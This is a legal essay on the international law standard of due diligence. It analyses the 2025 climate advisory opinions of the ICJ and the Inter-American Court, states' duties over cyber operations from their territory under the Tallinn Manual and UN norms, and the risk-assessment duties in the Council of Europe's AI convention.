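In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice held that judges must assess diligence on the facts of each case. On its own, this rule would let any government answer a complaint about its emissions by pointing to its special circumstances. In paragraph 137 of its 2025 climate opinion, the Court held that judges can assess each case on its facts and still identify a general standard of conduct, based on the overall character of the risk.

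Climate change suited a general standard because the risk is "indisputably established" and every state contributes to it and suffers from it. The Court therefore decided for all states at once how dangerous the activity is, and called the standard stringent, before considering what any particular state can do. A claimant state does not have to prove from scratch that emissions are dangerous. This approach would be harder to use for a hazard on which experts disagree.

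The judges could be so definite because the participants accepted the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC presents each finding either as a fact or with a stated level of confidence. The Court could therefore adopt a finding of "very high confidence" without choosing between rival experts, a choice it might have had to make in the whaling case.

This reliance has a drawback because the reports take years to prepare. The most recent set was complete in March 2023, more than two years before the opinion. The Court called the reports authoritative "at the time of their publication", so a party to a later case could argue that newer research has superseded them.

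### The elements of due diligence

In paragraphs 280 to 299, the Court went through the elements that determine what diligence requires.

In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice began with the duty to take appropriate measures, which, as in the Pulp Mills case, means adopting adequate rules and enforcing them vigilantly. A state's rules must be designed to achieve deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions, and must cover both public and private operators. Measures to adapt to a warmer climate, such as flood defences, also count because they reduce the harm.

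States must also "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess how likely and how serious the harm is. The International Law Commission had included a similar duty in its 2001 commentary. For example, a government that drains a large peat bog for farming cannot defend itself by saying that nobody had told it how much carbon the bog contained, because it should have found out.

The Court allowed an exception for states that lack the capacity to obtain scientific information or act on it properly. Their failure to take preventive measures may not be a lack of diligence. Judges would have to distinguish inability from lack of interest, and a government's other spending would be useful evidence. For example, a state that pays for detailed geological surveys to find oil would struggle to show that it could not afford to measure its emissions.

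New scientific or technological knowledge can also make the standard more demanding. The Court expects states to use readily available technology that can address a risk, though cost may be a crucial factor, depending on what a state can afford. Methane leaks from remote gas wells were once hard to find, but satellites can now detect large ones. Relying on occasional ground inspections might therefore have met the standard thirty years ago but might not today.

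When a technology brings risks of its own, the Court expects states to use it with "prudence and caution". The law of the sea tribunal had held that marine geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the ocean to counter climate change, would breach the Convention if it merely turned one type of pollution into another.

The Court then applied its rule from the Danube case that states must take current standards into consideration. These standards may come from non-binding texts, such as some decisions of the conferences of the parties to the climate treaties, or recommended technical practices. The law of the sea tribunal had explained that a similar duty requires a state to consider a non-binding standard in good faith, but not to adopt it. In practice, a government that uses its own method of counting emissions will need a reason for rejecting the usual one. Governments that accepted a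 text because it was not binding may feel that the courts have changed what they agreed to. The effect is limited, however, because a state with a good reason can still depart from the standard.

The Court agreed with the 2011 seabed opinion that a state is not diligent if it ignores plausible indications of a risk. This precautionary standard matters more for uncertain questions, such as how soon a particular ice sheet might collapse, than for the basic link between emissions and warming, which is settled.

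Diligence also includes procedural steps, and a state can be responsible for omitting them even if its other measures are adequate. A single power station has no measurable effect on the global climate, so an ordinary environmental impact assessment may miss its contribution to climate change. The Court therefore accepted that states may assess emissions through general procedures that cover many activities together. But it also considered individual assessments important for particularly significant projects, and these assessments may include "downstream effects". For a new oil field, these effects would include the emissions from burning the oil.

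States must sometimes notify and consult other states. The Court thought this especially appropriate when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate, for example when a government changes its policy on extracting fossil fuels. It did not say which states should receive notice or how long they should have to reply.

The Court acknowledged in paragraph 300 that applying these elements "may be a complex operation", but held that judges should determine objectively whether and how each one applies. It did not rank the elements by importance, so it would be difficult to compare a state with excellent research and poor enforcement to one where the reverse is true.

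### How capabilities change the standard

Both climate opinions hold richer states to a higher standard, whereas in 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber had generally refused to apply a lower standard to developing states that sponsor mining. The wording of Article 194(1) partly explains the difference, because it requires states to use the best practicable means at their disposal "in accordance with their capabilities". But ITLOS reached the same conclusion on Article 194(2), which has no such words. Another difference is that states choose whether to sponsor mining, while every economy produces emissions.

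The International Court of Justice relied on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which governs the climate treaties and takes account of states' past emissions as well as their present means. The Court cited an IPCC estimate that developed countries produced 57 per cent of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries produced 0.4 per cent.

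A country that industrialised recently may have plenty of money and engineers but a short history of emissions. The Court recognised that many states fall between the extremes and declined to sort them into two fixed groups. The standard demands more of a state as its economy and capacity grow (para. 292), so it can rise for one country even if the science stays the same.

Poor states still have to use all the means at their disposal, and limited resources do not justify "undue delay". The Court did not explain how to tell whether a delay is undue.

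### National targets under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement shows how obligations of conduct and result work together. Each party must submit a national climate target, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. The Court rejected several governments' argument that they had complete discretion over the target's content.

The Court first had to decide what the targets are meant to achieve. Under the text of the Paris Agreement, the parties aim to keep warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Court held that 1.5°C had become the primary goal because the parties had agreed on this in later decisions, including those of their 2021 and 2023 conferences, which it treated as agreements on how to interpret the treaty. The Paris Agreement therefore became more demanding between 2015 and 2023, although its temperature clause did not change. Australia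 could not show such agreement in the whaling case because Japan had not supported the resolutions on which Australia relied.

A wealthy country that promised in 2020 to cut its emissions by 40 per cent by 2030 owes a new target in 2025. Submitting one is an obligation of result, so a country that submits nothing is in breach even if it tried to prepare one. The new target must also go further than the old one, so the country cannot just repeat the 40 per cent.

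A target of 41 per cent would be progress, but the Paris Agreement also calls for the country's "highest possible ambition". The Court held that each party must do its utmost to meet this standard, and that its target must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the 1.5°C goal. The country would have trouble defending 41 per cent if it had cheap wind power and had never studied whether it could do more.

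Carrying out the target is an obligation of conduct, so the country must take measures reasonably capable of achieving it but does not guarantee success. A country that misses its target because a drought empties its hydroelectric reservoirs and it has to burn gas has not necessarily been negligent. A country that never passed the laws it needed is in breach, even if a recession lowers emissions enough to meet the target.

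The distinction between obligations of conduct and result is less clear under the 1992 UN climate convention. The Court treated the adoption of national policies as an obligation of result, but held that a state does not meet it by adopting policies "as a mere formality". The policies must be able to achieve the required goal. Judges therefore have to examine the quality of the policies, much as they would when assessing effort.

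States outside the Paris Agreement still have customary duties. The Court considered that compliance with the climate treaties suggests substantial compliance with custom, whereas a state that has not joined them must show that its own policies conform. This matters for the United States, which left the agreement in January 2026.

### Emissions from private companies

Some governments argued that they were not responsible for emissions from private companies. The Court answered in paragraph 428 that a state can be responsible for its own failure to take the regulatory measures needed to limit those emissions. This does not require attributing the companies' conduct to the state.

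The Court also said that fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies may involve a wrongful act. The breach lies in failing to take appropriate action to protect the climate, not in emitting greenhouse gases as such, and the Court did not hold that every oil licence is unlawful. A claimant challenging a licence would therefore have to show why a diligent government would have refused it or attached stricter conditions.

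### What the Inter-American Court added

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, the regional court of the Organization of American States, adopted its opinion on 29 May 2025, according to *One Year Later* (Guiao and Santos, 2026). The Court derived a right to a healthy climate from the right to a healthy environment, and required "enhanced" due diligence to protect it. Such diligence includes thorough risk assessment, continuous monitoring, public access to information and supervision of companies.

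These elements overlap with the International Court of Justice's list, but the duty is owed to people as well as to other states. A farmer or an Indigenous community could rely on it against their own government, even if no neighbouring state complained.

A divided Inter-American Court also went further than the other two by recognising that nature has rights and finding that a peremptory norm prohibits conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecological balance on which life depends. A Colombian court soon used part of this opinion. IGSD's *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion from the Inter-American Court* reports that on 21 July 2025 the Administrative Tribunal of Santander recognised the Santurbán páramo, a high-altitude wetland, as a subject of rights and prohibited new mining licences there.

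### Applying "stringent" to one country

None of the three courts had to decide whether a particular government had done enough. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf thought the International Court of Justice had made its task too easy, and Papadaki's *In a general manner* reports his complaint that it had produced a "scholarly dissertation". In his view, the General Assembly had asked about the legal consequences when certain states harm more vulnerable ones, and the Court had turned this into a question about states in general.

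Yusuf's reading fits the island states' purpose in seeking an opinion. But naming the states at fault would have brought the judges close to trying them without their consent or a proper examination of the evidence. Papadaki sees the generality as an advantage because it leaves later courts and lawyers room to develop the law.

The Court held that national targets, "when taken together", must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but it provided no formula for dividing the effort among states. If the total falls short, this therefore does not show which state's target is too low.

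One possible method starts from a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit before warming passes a given level. EJIL: Talk!'s *Fair Share Obligations in Climate Change Litigation* (2026) cites an IPCC estimate of 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. A hypothetical country with 1 per cent of the world's people and 2 per cent of its emissions would emit about 0.8 billion tonnes a year. Dividing the budget by population would give it 5 billion tonnes, or about six years of emissions at its current rate. Dividing it by current emissions would give it 10 billion tonnes, which would last twice as long. Counting past emissions could reduce its share further.

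Scientists can estimate the total budget, but their estimates don't determine which of these ways of dividing it is right. A court can still require a government to choose one and defend it. In January 2026 the District Court of The Hague ruled on a claim by Greenpeace and residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. It found that the Netherlands was not making an equitable contribution to the 1.5°C goal, and counted against the government that it had not quantified its share of the remaining budget. This resembles the whaling judgment, where Japan lost largely because it could not explain its numbers. The case is under appeal.

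### Causation and compensation

EJIL: Talk!'s *“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* notes that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea dealt only with what states must do, not with the consequences of breach. The International Court of Justice considered both.

The International Court of Justice held that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not" (para. 433). This is difficult to reconcile with its 2007 ruling that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. The Court did not discuss the difference, which has little practical effect here because emissions are already harming the climate.

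Compensation requires causation, and the Court kept the test under which Bosnia's claim had failed. A claimant must show first that climate change caused the event, which science can often establish, and then how far the damage can be attributed to a particular state. The Court rejected both the argument that causation is impossible to prove and the argument that judges should presume it. It also held that an injured state can sue one polluting state without suing all the others.

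An example shows how difficult the second part is. Suppose a flood made worse by climate change does 1 billion dollars of damage to an island state, which sues a country responsible for 5 per cent of past emissions. A proportional share would be 50 million dollars. But not all of the country's emissions were wrongful, and some predate any duty to limit them. If a diligent government would have reduced its share to 4 per cent, the breach accounts for about one percentage point, or roughly 10 million dollars of the damage. The judges would also have to decide how much of the flood damage would have occurred without climate change. The Court did not adopt this or any other calculation.

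Judge Georg Nolte worried that the opinion might raise "false hopes" because it did not make clear enough how hard climate cases are to litigate. His concern is justified for compensation claims, which require proof of causation. A claim that only asks a court to declare a breach avoids this problem, and even an uninjured state can bring one, since the Court held that these duties are owed to all states. But both sides must still have accepted a court's jurisdiction, and many large emitters have not.

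### How courts and governments have used the opinions

National courts have used the International Court of Justice's opinion mainly to interpret their own law. In September 2025 Canada's Federal Court struck out the latest version of a claim by Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs that the country's climate policy is inadequate. The court found it too broad but let the chiefs amend it. According to Cornerstone Barristers, the judge wrote that the opinion does not bind Canadian courts but can influence how they read domestic law.

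In June 2026 a Paris court relied on the opinion in a case against the oil company TotalEnergies. A French law of 2017 requires large companies to publish a plan to identify and prevent serious harm to people and the environment. The company argued that the law did not cover global warming because no single firm can prevent it. The court disagreed and gave the company six months to add emissions from customers' use of its fuels to its risk assessment. The ruling applied a French statute on corporate due diligence, so it does not mean that international law binds companies directly. But it does show that judges are unwilling to excuse a large emitter on the ground that others emit too.

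Governments were more divided. On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution welcoming the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", as quoted in IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*. The vote was 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026) reports that the resolution is not binding and that the United States had lobbied against it.

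The majority is useful evidence that most governments accept the Court's account of their duties, but weaker evidence that they will act on it. The opponents include several of the world's largest oil producers. A few weeks before the vote, Tabak (2026), in *What Impact for the ICJ’s Ambitious Climate Case*, found that concrete policy advances had been limited.

The opinions have also influenced the International Law Commission's project on due diligence. In her first report, Ridings argued that the opinions clarify which factors judges should consider, and so help keep due diligence from becoming too flexible to be useful. Papadaki is less convinced and thinks the report does not yet identify those factors clearly. As of July 2026, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights had not yet given its own climate opinion.

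## Cyber operations launched from a state's territory

A state's diligence is harder to judge for cyber operations than for greenhouse gas emissions, which do measurable physical damage and come from sources governments know about, such as power stations. A hacker in one country can rent a server in another and use it to lock a hospital's files in a third, without breaking anything physical. The governments of the first two countries may not know about it. States disagree about whether international law requires them to act in such cases and, if so, how much they must do.

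In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American oil pipeline, with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) recounts that the FBI identified the attackers as a group named DarkSide. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was responsible, but there was evidence that the group was based in Russia, whose authorities "have some responsibility to deal with this". Without proof that Russia was behind the attack, the United States could only complain that Russia had failed to deal with criminals on its territory. However, the US government does not accept that international law imposes a general duty on states to deal with such criminals.

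CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, published by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, quotes the positions of about 25 states and the African Union. Israel argues that lawyers cannot simply copy the environmental rules, because a government usually controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, whereas most of cyberspace is private and decentralised. Japan and Norway note that the target of an attack often cannot prove who carried it out. They see this as a reason for a duty of diligence, which lets the target hold the state where the attack originated responsible for its own failure to act.

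### The Tallinn Manual's two rules

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), edited by Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, sets out how a group of independent experts convened by a centre in Tallinn thought existing international law applies to cyber operations. It does not bind any state. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for certain operations against other states. Rule 7 requires it to take all feasible measures to end those operations.

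The duty covers only operations that are contrary to another state's rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for it. Although a criminal gang cannot, strictly speaking, violate a rule that binds only states, the experts included private operations if the consequences are serious enough, since otherwise the duty would not cover most ransomware.

The experts drew the harm threshold by analogy from environmental law, but set it higher than the International Law Commission's 2001 articles do, where "significant" harm need not be serious. They conceded that the threshold was unsettled, and some preferred a lower one. The Dutch and Czech governments do not require physical damage, and the Czech paper gives attacks on medical facilities as an example. Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions. An hour-long outage of a ministry website would therefore not trigger the duty, but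 a week-long outage of a hospital network probably would.

The state must also know about the operation. Actual knowledge may come from its own intelligence service or from a complaint by the victim. The experts also accepted constructive knowledge, where the state did not know but should have. Under Norway's position, a state is more likely to be at fault for missing malware that is publicly known and easy to detect than for missing a sophisticated new tool. Constructive knowledge also helps the victim, who can point to objective evidence instead of proving what foreign officials knew.

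The measures feasible for a state under Rule 7 depend on its resources and the circumstances. For example, a state might arrest the hackers or order a hosting company to disconnect a server.

### Whether a state has to watch its networks

Most of the Tallinn experts rejected a general duty to prevent harmful operations, and with it any duty to monitor networks. They thought the burden would be unreasonable because no government could defend against every possible threat. They also relied on the requirement that a state know of the operation, since it cannot know of an attack that nobody has yet decided to launch.

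The argument from knowledge is weaker than the argument from burden. Under the 2001 articles, a state must find out which activities on its territory are dangerous, even though it cannot know in advance which plant will have an accident. It is also hard to say when a government "should have known" if it never has to look. The argument from burden is more convincing because so much traffic crosses a country every second and attackers work hard to hide. Authoritarian governments might also use a duty to monitor as a pretext for spying on their citizens.

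Some scholars want a broader duty. In *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, Coco and de Souza Dias criticise the "all-or-nothing" debate over whether a special cyber rule exists and argue that a patchwork of existing duties already protects states and people. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* summarises the measures they would expect of a diligent state, including laws against malicious cyber activity, a central cybersecurity organisation, trained staff and some monitoring. They distinguish this monitoring from surveillance because it would only involve broadly assessing systems and scanning for suspicious patterns. In practice the line may be hard to draw, since the same equipment can often do both.

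Several governments take a position between the Tallinn experts and these scholars. Austria thinks a state need not watch its infrastructure at all times but must have a minimum of government equipment and capacity. Costa Rica expects "a reasonable degree of vigilance" and basic protective measures, such as a computer emergency response team to handle serious incidents. Ireland would require a state to take preventive steps once it is aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend a harmful operation.

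Austria's approach fits the older cases best. The *Alabama* arbitrators refused to excuse Britain for a gap in its statutes, and a government without the legal power to order a server offline cannot stop an attack, however quickly it hears of it. The cost need not be high. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* suggests that a poor state's basic response team could be a few designated officials whose contact details other governments have.

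Austria also describes due diligence as a variable standard that may change with new technology or new assessments of risk. Even without a duty to monitor, the rule can therefore become more demanding. Suppose only a few intelligence agencies can detect a type of malware in one year, and five years later any response team can find it with a free scanner. A state that missed the malware in the first year could plausibly say it had no way of knowing, but it would struggle to say so after the scanner became available.

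### The United Nations norm

Governments have discussed the subject at the United Nations since 2004, at first in small groups of experts. In 2015 one of these groups agreed on norm 13(c), under which states should not knowingly let others use their territory for cyber operations that break international law. It is one of 11 norms that the group called voluntary and non-binding. A state that ignores norm 13(c) therefore does not break international law by that alone, although it may break a binding rule that covers the same conduct.

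Another expert group explained in 2021 that, under the norm, a state is expected to take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end the activity. UNIDIR quotes the condition that this applies only if the state is "aware" or has been "notified in good faith" that someone is carrying out a wrongful act from or through its territory. The group did not expect states to monitor all activity on their networks. It also asked a notified state to acknowledge receipt, which does not mean agreeing with the complaint. The 2021 text is narrower than the Tallinn rules because it does not mention what a state should have known.

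A working group open to all UN members then met from 2021 to 2025. The United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) repeats norm 13(c) and welcomes further discussion of it. On due diligence as a matter of law, the report records only that states expressed views "without prejudice to their positions". According to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), the European Union complained on 10 July 2025 that the draft left out years of discussion on due diligence and other legal questions. The group adopted the report by consensus the next day. The United States refused to accept a separate group on international law in the permanent body that would follow, fearing that some states would use such a group to push for new binding obligations.

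That permanent body, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* describes annual plenary sessions, two thematic groups and a review conference every five years. The Mechanism is a forum for negotiation and has not made due diligence binding.

The working group's most practical product may be a directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024, because a duty that depends on notice is of little use if the victim does not know whom to notify. The UN Secretariat tests the directory every six months by sending the contacts a message.

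### How states divide in 2026

*Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* counts more than 25 states that by 2023 had described cyber due diligence as binding. The African Union followed with a common position in January 2024.

| Position | Who holds it | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence is binding | Austria, Costa Rica, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the African Union, among others | Sovereignty over territory brings a duty to protect other states' rights there |
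| No binding rule exists yet | Argentina, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States | States have not shown enough practice that they accept as law |
| The question is open | Canada, New Zealand and Singapore | The rule's status or content needs more study |
| States need a new treaty | China, Cuba, Iran and Russia | Existing law does not fit cyberspace automatically, and voluntary norms are not enough |

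Britain argues that states would not have called the norm non-binding if a customary rule already existed. The label is weak evidence against such a rule because the 2025 report states that the norms do not replace or alter binding obligations, and a text that needs everyone's agreement tends to contain only what the most reluctant government will accept. Canada has not decided whether a binding rule exists, but it does not think the 2015 text rules one out.

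The objection about practice is much stronger, because most cyber operations and responses are secret, which leaves little visible practice to support a custom. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* cites leaked national security documents as evidence that governments often know of malicious activity and choose to leave it alone, partly to avoid revealing what they can detect. Supporters rely heavily on the Corfu Channel judgment, but Albania had conceded the general duty in that case, so the Court heard no argument about it. In the Bosnian case, the Court expressly declined to decide whether states have a general obligation to prevent others from breaking international law.

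Opponents also worry about countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps an injured state may take to make another state meet its obligations. Switzerland and France think a failure of diligence can justify them. If states don't agree on what diligence requires, one might retaliate against another that believes it has done enough. The law limits this risk by requiring a warning and a proportionate response. France also rules out using force against a state merely because it failed to stop hackers, whereas most of the Tallinn experts would allow self-defence in some extreme cases.

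The disagreement is narrower once a state has received notice. The United States denies the general obligation but believes a state notified of harmful activity "must take reasonable steps" to address it. South Africa used almost the same words in July 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). At that session, 33 states, including Brazil, Canada and Egypt, proposed state responsibility and due diligence as a topic for further work. Estonia spoke of an obligation, while Vanuatu referred to "due diligence expectations". Israel again warned against assuming that rules from the physical world apply unchanged.

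More than 100 states have published a legal position on cyberspace, alone or through a regional organisation. Not all of them support a binding duty of diligence, but the balance of published opinion has moved towards one since 2019. Supporters still have to show that they act on that duty.

### An attack through a transit state

Suppose criminals in state A attack hospitals in state B through a rented server in state C. State B traces the traffic to the server and sends C a notice with its address, the times of the connections and a sample of the malware. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in cyberspace* lists the role of transit states like C as an unsettled question. Australia, Norway and the African Union take the due diligence obligation to cover operations that merely pass through a state's territory.

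None of the positions sets a deadline in hours. Switzerland comes closest, since it requires a state to close any loopholes "immediately" and help trace the incident. The times below therefore illustrate what each reading might require of a well-equipped government. Hour 0 is when the notice arrives.

| Time | Voluntary norm only | Tallinn Rules 6 and 7 | Broader duty of vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
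| Months before | C has no legal duty to prepare | C has no duty to prepare or monitor | C must have a response team and the legal power to act against a server |
| 12 hours before notice, as the attack begins | Nobody expects C to act unless it is aware of the attack | C must act only if it knows or should know, for example because the malware is easy to detect | C may be at fault if reasonable scanning would have found the attack |
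| Hours 0 to 1 | C should acknowledge the notice | C must start checking a credible notice | Officials on call must check the notice and alert the hosting company |
| Hours 1 to 6 | C should take reasonable steps within its capacity | C must have the server disconnected if the notice proves correct and this is feasible | C must also save the server's records and help B trace the attackers |
| Hours 6 to 24, if the attackers move to another server in C | C should act again once it is aware of the new server | C must act again once it knows or should know of the new server | C must search for related servers itself |
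| If C ignores the notice | B can protest, but C has not broken a binding rule | C has committed a wrongful act, and B may consider countermeasures | C is also responsible for any failure to prepare |

The readings differ most before the notice and after a refusal to act. Between hours 1 and 6, C would do much the same thing under each reading, so a government that responds promptly may never need to decide which is correct.

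State C should not disconnect a server merely because another government asks. The notice might be mistaken, and the server might also host two hundred legitimate businesses. If it does, C could have the hosting company isolate the criminals' account, which might take an hour longer but do much less damage. The delay is not negligence if C can show that it used the extra hour to isolate the account.

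The attackers may also switch to a server in another country soon after State C cuts them off, but C will still have met its obligation because it is one of conduct. State A bears greater responsibility if it knows about the group, since it can arrest the criminals, while C can only remove one of their tools.

A small state might manage far less in the same six hours. Kiribati told the July session that the three people in its delegation were together responsible for the country's cybersecurity mandate, incident response and legal work. Canada would probably excuse a state with limited technical means for failing to detect an operation, but would expect it to respond once it knew. A government like Kiribati's could respond reasonably by acknowledging the notice, telephoning the hosting company and asking another state for technical help.

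## The Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence

No treaty settles what diligence states owe over cyber operations, but one does address the risks of artificial intelligence systems. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, would require governments to adopt measures to assess and reduce the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Too few signatories have ratified it to bring it into force, and its wording leaves each government wide discretion.

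### Negotiation and status

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. It began work on the treaty in 2019. It lists its members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, as participants in the drafting, which China did not join. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry also took part. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and ten signatories signed it in Vilnius on 5 September.

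The convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU. Because of the waiting period, the convention cannot be in force in December 2026, even if other signatories have ratified it since October.

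The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, two months after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three members still have to ratify. Switzerland has decided to do so, but according to Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial intelligence*, it will not consult on the necessary legislation until spring 2027. In Britain, Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a member of the House of Lords asking when the government would ratify the convention, which it had signed nearly two years earlier.

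Under general treaty law, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. This obligation is much weaker than a duty to carry out Article 16, which contains the duties on risk.

### Article 16 in practice

Article 16 requires governments to have measures to identify, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). These measures must take account of the severity and probability of the potential harm. For example, if a welfare office plans to use an AI system to select benefit claims for fraud checks, one risk is that the system picks out members of one ethnic group. Prevention and mitigation could include having an official review each case before anyone loses money.

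The measures must apply repeatedly over the life of the system and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before the system's first use and after significant changes, and take account of the views of people whose rights are at stake. The government must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

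The convention does not classify these duties as obligations of conduct or of result, but its wording supports the following reading.

| Part of Article 16 | Type of obligation | What each party decides |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks | Result for having measures, conduct for their quality | Whether to pass new laws, rely on old ones or use other measures |
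| Take due account of severity and probability | Conduct | How to measure them and how much risk to accept |
| Repeat the process and monitor the system | Result for including these steps, conduct for doing them well | How often and how closely |
| Document risks, impacts and the approach to managing them | Mostly result | The format and level of detail |
| Require testing before first use and after significant changes | Result, but only where testing is appropriate | When testing is appropriate, what it covers and who does it |
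| Seek to ensure that adverse impacts are adequately addressed | Conduct | Which remedies or safeguards to use |
| Assess the need for a ban or moratorium | Result for making the assessment | Which uses are incompatible with rights and what to do about them |

The rule on testing works partly like the duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment, because a court could check whether national law required a test before release. It would find it harder to decide whether testing was "appropriate". Similarly, a government that never considers bans breaches its duty to consider them, but one that considers them in good faith and adopts none probably does not.

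The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) helps readers understand the text but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. The report uses "obligation of result" for a different duty, which is to bring domestic law into line with human rights law. It adds that states may choose their own means, so its use of the term is close to Roberto Ago's rather than the French one.

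### How much the parties can choose

According to the explanatory report, the purpose of Article 16 is to provide a "uniform approach" to assessing risk. But the report also assumes that each party is best placed to make its own regulatory choices, which makes uniformity unlikely. One government could classify systems by risk in legislation, while another could leave the assessment to the organisations that build or use them. A party may also require those organisations to assess only certain categories of system.

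The words "adopt or maintain" allow a government to rely on laws it already has, such as a data protection act. Administrative measures and non-binding guidance may also be enough. According to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), participants in February 2026 talks on implementing the convention focused on voluntary industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards. Switzerland is also preparing binding rules, including on risk assessment.

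Under the explanatory report, an assessment may also consider a system's expected benefits to society, which the International Law Commission kept out of its definition of risk. A government bound by Article 16 still couldn't use those benefits to avoid an assessment, since it needs one before it can weigh them against the risks. But a large estimated saving for taxpayers could make a serious risk to a few hundred claimants look acceptable.

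The standard can still rise despite this discretion. The drafters wanted the convention to cover future risks, and the explanatory report expects existing national rules to remain "sufficient and effective" as AI evolves. The convention also has no end date and uses general words such as "adequate". In the San Juan case, the International Court of Justice presumed that the meaning of a general term could evolve in a treaty with no end date. A test that was adequate for a chatbot in 2024 may therefore be inadequate for a later system that can operate a computer by itself.

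### The HUDERIA method

Article 16 does not prescribe a method of assessment. The committee that drafted the convention adopted one in November 2024, called HUDERIA, for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts, which the welfare office could apply as follows:

1. Officials study the system's design and the setting in which they will use it, and decide whether the risks call for a fuller assessment.
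2. They identify the people it could affect and consult them, including claimants.
3. They assess each possible harm by its gravity, the number of people affected, whether anyone can reverse it, and its probability.
4. They plan how to avoid or reduce the harm, and how to provide a remedy if it still occurs.

The office would repeat the process when the system or its setting changed. A wrongly stopped payment might be easy to reverse after a week, but not after the claimant has lost their home, so the assessment should consider how quickly the office corrects mistakes.

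HUDERIA is non-binding guidance, and a party to the convention may use all of it, adapt it or choose another method. It could still matter in a dispute, because a court may judge diligence by non-binding standards, as in the Pulp Mills case. A government that assessed fewer factors than HUDERIA recommends would then need to explain why its method was good enough.

### What the convention leaves out

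Companies build most advanced AI systems, but the convention is less strict about them than about public authorities. Each party must apply it to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a party must "address" the risks in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. It must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures".

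The declarations in the Dutch database already differ. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private actors, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, which its declaration does not specify. A party that ignored the risks from companies would be in breach, so Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* goes too far in describing the text as not explicitly covering private use of AI. But under the explanatory report, voluntary measures are one way to meet the duty, so a government might do fairly little and still comply.

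A party also does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a ministry or a contractor carries them out. These activities must still comply with other international law, including human rights law. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, so the same system may be exempt when an intelligence agency uses it to track spies but not when a hospital uses it. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it does not cover matters of national defence at all.

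The third exclusion covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, as a trial of face recognition on a public street could. A developer that intends to release a system cannot rely on the exclusion indefinitely, because under the explanatory report a released system should in principle comply with the convention, including in its design and development.

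The convention would mostly not apply to a model that a company only studies internally, however capable the model is. This is less clear if the company's staff also use the model for their daily work, because the convention does not define "made available for use". Governments must still exchange information, where appropriate, about significant risks that have arisen in research. That could give other states some warning, but only if the government concerned knows what the company has found.

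### Supervision without a court

Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference consists of government representatives and has no fixed schedule of meetings. It can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention. Its recommendations are not binding, but according to the explanatory report, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith.

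Each party must also have at least one national oversight body with enough independence, powers, expertise and resources to check compliance. This body may matter more than the conference, since a national regulator can inspect a system while the conference mainly reads reports. Establishing the body is an obligation of result, but whether it has enough expertise is again a matter of judgment.

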